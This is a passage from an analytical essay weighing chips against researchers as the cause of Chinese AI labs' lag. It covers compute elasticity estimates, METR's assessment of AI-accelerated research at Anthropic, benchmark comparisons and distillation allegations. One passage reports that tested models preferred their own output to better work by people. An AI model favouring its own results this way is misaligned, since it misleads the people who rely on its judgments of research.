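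The ratio changed a lot, and Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can replace compute quite easily.

But frontier models also grew much larger over those years. In 2016, a researcher could test an idea at close to full size for a tiny fraction of what such a test costs now. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another model, which measures research compute by the number of frontier-sized training runs it could support. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to salaries. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

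One study has therefore produced results at both ends of the debate, and neither is reliable. The labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same level for every company in every year, which leaves very little variation to base an estimate on. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate using frontier-sized experiments in particular could be badly wrong. The other estimate, 2.58, fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

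Later work hasn't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the problem aside, noting only that experimental compute could strongly complement research labor.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Whitfill and Wu's two models make different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result of the full-size run, a lab with few chips can still test many ideas. Otherwise, only labs with plenty of compute can find out what works.

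The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements, including the move to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), made training 7.9 times as efficient. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023.

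Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the difference comes from methods that work better the more compute a lab uses. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew steadily with the size of the training run. If that trend holds up to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the transformer was 352 times as efficient at that scale, even before later refinements. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

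Some methods give a smaller benefit to a lab with less compute, which makes it harder for that lab to make up for its missing chips with research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which the transformer's advantage rises from 6.3 times to 26 times as compute grows thirtyfold. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute gets a gain about 2.6 times smaller. Such methods are also harder for that lab to discover, because they look unremarkable in small tests.

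Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, though, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's V3. Their largest estimates rely on extrapolating a trend across about five orders of magnitude. The researchers didn't test better training data, and they covered methods only up to 2023, before labs began training models to reason.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that scale dependence matters much from one year to the next. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company triples its training compute and finds that its new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's. At last year's scale, the same methods might be 2.5 times as efficient. His reasoning is sound, because the transformer's advantage became huge only after labs had scaled up for years, and no method from last year has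 had that long. By this logic, a Chinese lab with a few times less compute than its American rivals would lose only a little of what each year's new methods offer.

### How fast methods improve

The speed of algorithmic progress determines how long a shortage of chips keeps a lab behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it uses three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way, so the differences between them show the effect of compute alone. If a model is better than its compute would predict, the difference must come from better methods or data.

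On their scale, ability rose by 0.297 a year beyond what compute explained, and multiplying compute by about 2.7 was worth 0.168. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. The range is very wide, from no improvement at all to a factor of 50, mainly because the three generations of Llama give such different answers. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

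Epoch AI's best guess, from a survey of estimates, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. It attributes much of this to better data, including text that labs generate with other models. Labs that are catching up may improve faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of ability and finds that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that most of that result comes from a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, because almost any later model is more efficient.

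With the sixfold estimate, one can work out how far behind a lab should be if it lacks nothing but chips. Suppose a Chinese lab learns every new method as soon as its American rivals do but has 3.5 times less compute. If neither side's compute grows, it matches today's American model after

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 6} \approx 8 \text{ months}.$$

Gundlach and colleagues cite a long-run trend of training compute growing about fourfold each year. If both sides also follow that trend, the lag shrinks to about five months. Wang estimates that the real lag is six to nine months.

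So the chip shortage could explain most or all of China's lag, even if Chinese researchers are neither better nor worse than American ones. The close match is partly luck, since a twofold yearly improvement in methods would give a lag of 22 months and a fiftyfold one would give four. Real labs also don't learn every method immediately, which should lengthen the lag, while distillation should shorten it. But the calculation weakens a common argument for the talent view, that Chinese labs couldn't stay within months of the frontier on so few chips unless their researchers were exceptional. When methods improve this fast, having several times less compute sets a competent lab back only some months. The researchers do have to be good enough to put each new method to use quickly, and most countries don't have enough researchers who can.

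The lag also depends on the size of the compute gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a tenfold gap, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With that gap, the same calculation gives a lag of 15 months if compute stays fixed and nine months if it grows fourfold a year.

### Anthropic's two statements

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capabilities "have historically come from simply using more" compute. Seven months later, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, seemed to say the opposite in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train,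 and outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The statements are compatible because they cover different periods. According to the older estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite, training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the decade to 2023, while better methods contributed a factor of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly 60% of the combined gain. More recently, as Epoch AI also notes, capabilities have kept improving without much growth in training compute, so better methods and data must account for most of the progress.

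The two statements also concern different uses of compute. Anthropic's May paper was mostly about the compute used to train a model, although it added that labs need compute to discover better methods. Kaplan says training now takes less compute than people assumed, while the research behind it takes a great deal. The May paper argued for tighter export controls, and the longer history suited that argument better.

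Kaplan's figures suggest that a chip shortage limits a Chinese lab's experiments more than its final training runs. Huawei's data center at Horinger has an estimated capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, although its chips are harder to train on. At 40% of their rated speed, that many H100s would complete $10^{26}$ operations in about five weeks. A Chinese company could therefore do the final training run of many frontier models if it knew exactly what to do, but it couldn't run as many experiments as Anthropic ran to find out. This makes the quality of its researchers more important than the May paper implied, since they have to find good methods with fewer tests or work out what others have found.

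*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he confirmed the total includes reinforcement learning. But another user replied that the claim covers only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If they did, the best models could still be out of reach for a lab without enough chips.

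### Why better methods don't stay in one country

The formula for research speed describes how fast a lab discovers methods. But methods leak, so a country gains an advantage from its discoveries only while they stay secret. At sixfold progress a year, three months of discoveries have the same effect as about 1.6 times the compute. Even if Chinese labs made every discovery in the field and American labs always needed three months to copy them, the Chinese labs would make up for less than half of a 3.5-fold compute gap on a logarithmic scale. To make up for the whole gap, they would have to keep each method to themselves for about eight months.

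Developers can copy advances in AI quickly. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several companies had their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, though they knew only the outline of its design. They took seven months or less and used about half the computation. Their version scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original.

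American labs also copy. Epoch AI doubts that labs short of compute have better researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and labs with plenty of compute developed transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models. Those advances may partly reflect where talented people went to work, so we can't tell from them how much the chips contributed.

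A lab that copies other labs' methods still needs its own compute. Even when its engineers know that a method exists, they have to find the settings that work for their model, and a new training run may take another three months. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can draw on the whole field's published work. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, and that distillation helps them more than new or copied methods do. It doesn't rule out that a small team with few chips could make a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

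## Whether automated research makes human talent matter less

For most of AI's history, a lab that wanted more research done had to hire more researchers. Now it can also run more AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, including writing code and running experiments. If agents could do everything a researcher does, China's large supply of researchers would matter much less, and America would benefit more from its chips, which would run both the agents and their experiments.

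### When chips supply the researchers

The formula for research speed gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. The table uses Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 on labor. It assumes that each lab runs agents in proportion to its chips and that all labs have equally good agents. The middle row splits labor's exponent equally between people and agents.

| Who does the research | Speed from 2× human talent | Speed from 3.5× compute |
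|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| People and agents, equally important | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Agents only | 1.0 | 3.5 |

A lab with twice the talent nearly keeps up with a rival that has 3.5 times the compute if people do all the research, but the extra talent makes no difference if agents do it all. A lab with better models would also have better agents, so its lead could grow even if its share of the world's chips didn't.

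But agents may help researchers without replacing them. If two labs have the same agents, and those agents let every researcher get ten times as much done, the lab with twice as many good researchers still has twice the labor. AI researchers would have to be able to do the same work as human ones for the AI Futures Project to be right that a two- to fourfold talent advantage matters little compared with a thousandfold increase from AI.

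If agents still need someone to choose the problem and judge the result, people who do this well may become more valuable, because a bad choice now wastes the work of several agents and the chips they use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) likewise predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It adds that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

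China might not benefit if judgment became the scarce input in research. It leads in the number of researchers, but the United States had more of the top 2% in MacroPolo's 2022 data.

### How much faster research has become

The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts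 for about 80% of it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

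Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right that the information would help competitors, some of what labs are learning about automated research hasn't leaked yet. ByteDance can hire a researcher from Google, but it could get a Google agent's abilities only by distilling or stealing the model.

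Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling what researchers get done. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods, in turn, depend on experiments as well as research labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough estimate is that research labor would have to increase tenfold.

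This tenfold increase is like giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved it however many people it hired, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. If so, a country can't match the gains from good agents just by training more researchers.

Other estimates of the uplift differ widely.

- Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup from internal models at about 12 times, slightly above Cotra's figure.
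- In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output.
- OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

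The estimates cover different companies and questions, and people are bad at estimating their own productivity. Even so, a range from 1.7 to 12 is too wide to show how much human labor agents can replace.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. A lab whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and he estimates that AI's share falls below half once this extra compute is counted separately. In a hypothetical example using his exponents, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if research compute stays on its old trend, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles relative to that trend. Agents alone may therefore not be enough for a Chinese lab to reproduce Anthropic's speedup. It would also need more chips for experiments, which export controls make hard to get.

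Timing also matters, because China's chip shortage should ease in the 2030s. Anthropic's speedup is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself). If that pace continues, agents could take over most research while Chinese labs are still short of chips.

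### What agents can and can't do at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers have quickly increased their use of agents. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 by October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher, though an agent can run for a day without achieving anything.

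OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, measured success more directly. According to The Rundown AI, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

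OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. Chinese labs with few or poor chips depend heavily on engineers who can get more out of the hardware, and improving inference code is one of the main ways to do that. Because the agents are still bad at writing this code, human engineers probably keep more of their value in labs that have to use Huawei's chips.

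Agents seem to be good at finding faults in OpenAI's research systems. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This kind of help once required colleagues with experience of large clusters. Such clusters are less common in China, so good agents could reduce one advantage American labs get from having more chips to practice on.

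Researchers still chose what to work on. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, and complained about agents' research judgment. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

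### Two tests of research judgment

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, the best models met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in an agent that has to judge results.

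Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above October's best score. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. If models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ this much on real work, METR's doubling may also be a poor guide to how fast agents are getting better at research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment alone. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had a strong preference. A model has to identify the proposal they preferred in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%.

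With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The labels are opinions, though, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

A lab can find out whether a new training method saves compute by trying it, though safety proposals are harder to evaluate. An American lab could let its agents test a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the three that work, without much judgment from anyone. A Chinese lab with enough chips for only 20 tests needs someone who can tell which 20 to run. As long as agents have poor judgment, good human researchers should therefore matter most to the labs with the fewest chips, and export controls make those researchers more important to China.

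### Agents in Chinese labs

METR's and OpenAI's measurements cover American labs, so any estimate for Chinese labs has to start from the models they can use. Chinese labs can run their own models as agents, and no American company can cut off that access. But a lag of some months may matter a lot when automation moves this fast. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. (Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.) On that measure, a lab six months behind in August would have had almost no automated research. OpenAI's success rates suggest a smaller difference, since its agents in March already succeeded about half as often on two- to four-hour tasks as they did in October.

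Chinese labs can also use American models. Anthropic accuses them of doing so to speed up their own research, and in its pessimistic scenario for 2028 they stay close partly because they still have access. They presumably can't use the unreleased models that gave Anthropic's staff an estimated 12-fold speedup.

A chip shortage probably wouldn't stop a small Chinese lab from running many agents. If the 148 researchers and engineers who worked on DeepSeek's V3 each used $2,400 of AI a day, they would spend about $89 million over 250 working days. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek used for V3, that would rent about 5,000 H800s for a year. The lab might need fewer chips, because list prices include a profit, or more, because a few heavy users can raise the average well above the median. DeepSeek may have had 50,000 Hopper chips by early 2025 and raised $7 billion in 2026, so it probably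 has the chips and money to do this. Testing all the ideas those agents produce would take many more chips.

People also seem to remain hard to replace at DeepSeek. The leaked transcript suggests that Liang had half of his core researchers labeling data, which partly involves judging what a good answer looks like. He probably wouldn't have given them this work if agents could do it equally well.

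Any effect of automation on the capability gap would also take time to appear. Suppose Chinese labs are eight months behind when American labs double their speed, and the Chinese labs keep their old pace. The lag stays the same for eight months, because the Chinese labs are still reaching levels that the American labs passed before they sped up. After that it grows by half a month every month. If the speedup had begun in October 2025, the lag would have been between ten and eleven months by November 2026, longer than Wang's estimate of six to nine. With a speedup of only 1.4 times, METR's figure for all developers, the lag would have been a little over nine months. Wang's estimate is therefore some evidence that American labs as a group haven't doubled their speed while Chinese labs kept their old pace, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

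## Whether the gap has narrowed as China's research pool grew

China's share of elite AI researchers rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. If researchers largely determine how close a country's labs get to the frontier, China's lag should have shrunk over those years. It is hard to tell whether it did, because published estimates of the lag for 2026 alone range from about one month to nine months.

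### The lag since 2023

The longest series comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. American companies have built every top-ranked model on the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The 14-month gap must have begun in 2023, most likely with OpenAI's GPT-4, because DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored well above the American models of mid-2024. The four-month gap probably runs from the release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 to the release of R1.

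A lag also depends on which dates one compares. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on the index, and the first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8. The lag is three months if counted from o3's release in April 2025, and seven if counted from its announcement the previous December. Three more Chinese models, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out between September and December 2025 and scored about the same as Qwen3. By December, o3 had been out for eight months.

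The lag between US and Chinese models is therefore shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, which is also when most articles about the gap appear. It then grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out.

The scores are uncertain too. Qwen3's score could plausibly be about three points higher or lower. The best American score rose by roughly one point a month during 2025, so the lag could be about three months longer or shorter.

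### The US government's tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI treats models like students who sit an exam. It assumes that a model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

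$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

V4 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one competition. It did much worse on PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language (44% against 78%), and on a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). Developers can't easily train on either test, because CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and only a few outsiders have been given the puzzles. Questions from public tests may end up in a model's training data, or a company may buy practice material that closely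 resembles them.

DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind American models. According to CAISI, V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. V4 could be two or eight months behind, depending on the tests.

Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking it matched a model from February, a lag of four months. But GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 on PortBench and only one or two points higher on most of the other tests, so the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may be largely noise.

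Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. This is some of the better evidence that the gap narrowed, since one institute made both measurements, but it covers only hacking and only open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI's cyber index still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

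The two governments also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July, again only on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate the lag in months, but the difference was large. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks involving flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the American models took full control of the target about 20 times, and K3 never did.

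### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight. In V4's evaluation, hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, so those two tests made up two-fifths of the result. CAISI also had to estimate V4's hacking score from part of the test. A suite with more mathematics and science would have produced a much shorter lag.

Outsiders also can't check PortBench. They have some reason to want to, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls that a persistent American lead would help justify. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick tests because V4 did badly on them. But it could still have unintentionally chosen the kinds of task at which American models are best.

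Testing conditions also affect the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI chose to use the prompt, so it seems to have tried to be fair to the Chinese model. But it also limited how much text models could produce on some tasks, which hurts models that need longer to reach an answer. In July, it tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, and ordinary users can't get those versions.

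I would expect these choices to shift the result by a few months at most, though.

 Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, and their lags of four to seven months overlap with CAISI's six to eight.

### What user votes measure

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index gives a figure that makes the gap look tiny: the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena. Arena is a website where users see two anonymous answers to their request and vote for the better one. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so the expected share of votes for the leader is

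$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(1503-1464)/400}} \approx 56\%.$$

The 2.7% figure means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the leader would still win 56% of the votes, but its lead would shrink to 1.6%.

A model can trail narrowly in user votes and still be many months behind on hard tasks. Suppose most people ask for things like emails and recipes, so two models do equally well on nine requests out of ten, and the better model wins every vote on the tenth. It would then get 55% of the votes overall. Users may also be unable to tell which of two long proofs is correct.

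Kimi K3's results differ sharply between the two kinds of measure. In July it ranked first on Arena for front-end coding with 1,679 points, 48 more than Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. But it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Other percentages are just as hard to convert into months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

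### Kimi K3 and the months after it

K3's release on July 16 convinced many people that the gap had almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the release with earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. Fortune (2026) noted that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. The newsletter Interconnects, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, more cautiously put the gap at three to five months.

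The most careful comparison is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 scored between two Anthropic models released 49 and 37 days earlier, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, the writer's preliminary estimate is a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index gave more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and the writer thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

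By December, China's position on the Artificial Analysis index was much worse. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that American models held all top ten places on December 8. The best Chinese model, MiniMax's M4, ranked 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January.

Artificial Analysis had replaced the test, so most of that change can't be taken at face value. The new version gives 60% of its weight to questions that aren't public and 55% to complex agent tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, while its successor, GLM-5.4, scored 42 on the new one. But the gap also grew within the new version, from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The gap therefore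 seems larger on private questions, and a burst of American releases then widened it.

### Models that American labs haven't released

All these measurements compare public models, and American labs often have better unreleased ones. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this difference is probably the biggest reason Chinese labs appear to stay so close to American ones.

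Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview starting February 24, 2026. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about equally capable, reached the public in June, three and a half months later. Measuring the lag from Fable 5's release leaves out those months. That omission matters a great deal for AI research, because a lab can use its best model long before anyone else, though it doesn't matter to a customer choosing between public models.

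### Did the lag shrink as the talent pool grew?

The table shows how long Chinese labs took to match successive American models. The entries for GPT-4 and o1 are inferences from Epoch AI's published range.

| American model | Released | Chinese model that matched it | Months | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A model from about May 2024 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 4 | Epoch AI |
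| GPT-5 | August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 | scaling01 |

The lag shrank after 2023, but nearly all of the reduction had happened by January 2025. No later model in the table came closer than R1, even though China's share of elite researchers was much higher by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Dan Wang still put the lag at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

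The formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of how much the gap should have narrowed. The ratio of Chinese to American elite researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. With the AI Futures Project's implied exponent of 0.47, this would increase the speed of Chinese research relative to American research by a factor of about 1.4. If both countries progressed equally fast in 2022 and China's advantage then grew steadily, Chinese labs would have gained about seven months by the end of 2025, enough to halve a 14-month lag.

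That fits the early figures fairly well, but the same assumptions don't fit the later ones. At 1.4 times the American speed, an eight-month lag at the end of 2025 would have fallen below four months by November 2026. Either something held Chinese labs back, or the extra researchers helped less than the formula implies. Some may not have had time to help yet, since many NeurIPS authors are students who won't join a lab for years.

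A roughly steady lag is consistent with two explanations. China's growing research workforce may have made up for a widening chip gap, or the added researchers may have made little difference because any competent lab can follow the leaders some months behind.

Comparisons with other labs offer limited evidence. The French company Mistral can buy American chips freely, and France has far fewer AI researchers than China. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as a Claude model from seven months earlier. This suggests that a lab can follow American labs that closely without a huge national talent pool, although Mistral's score is very uncertain. Google, however, probably has more compute than any other American company and was still behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July, so chips alone don't determine a lab's position either.

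### Distillation

American officials and companies say that Chinese labs stay close partly through distillation. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to improve K3. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation campaigns to Chinese labs, and OpenAI has made similar allegations against DeepSeek.

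DeepSeek has denied part of this. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have contained some AI-generated text. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 entirely to more training after the initial stage, with more practice tasks and more compute.

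The Decoder thinks K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. But K3 was also far behind in difficult mathematics, which Anthropic doesn't block. And GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, whereas by this explanation a distilled model should be further behind in hacking. Moonshot may instead have concentrated on coding and office work. None of the 35 tests it published for K3 covered hacking.

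Fable had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so its outputs could have affected only the last stages of K3's training. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

Experts disagree about how much distillation matters. Epoch AI concluded that it helps labs with little compute more than new or copied methods do. Lambert doesn't consider it the main factor, because a lab can't distill the practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error, or the systems that run them at scale. But he thinks Chinese labs could use simple methods to extract American models' hidden reasoning. Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of Chinese progress, but nobody outside the labs can say whether it accounts for one month of that progress or six.

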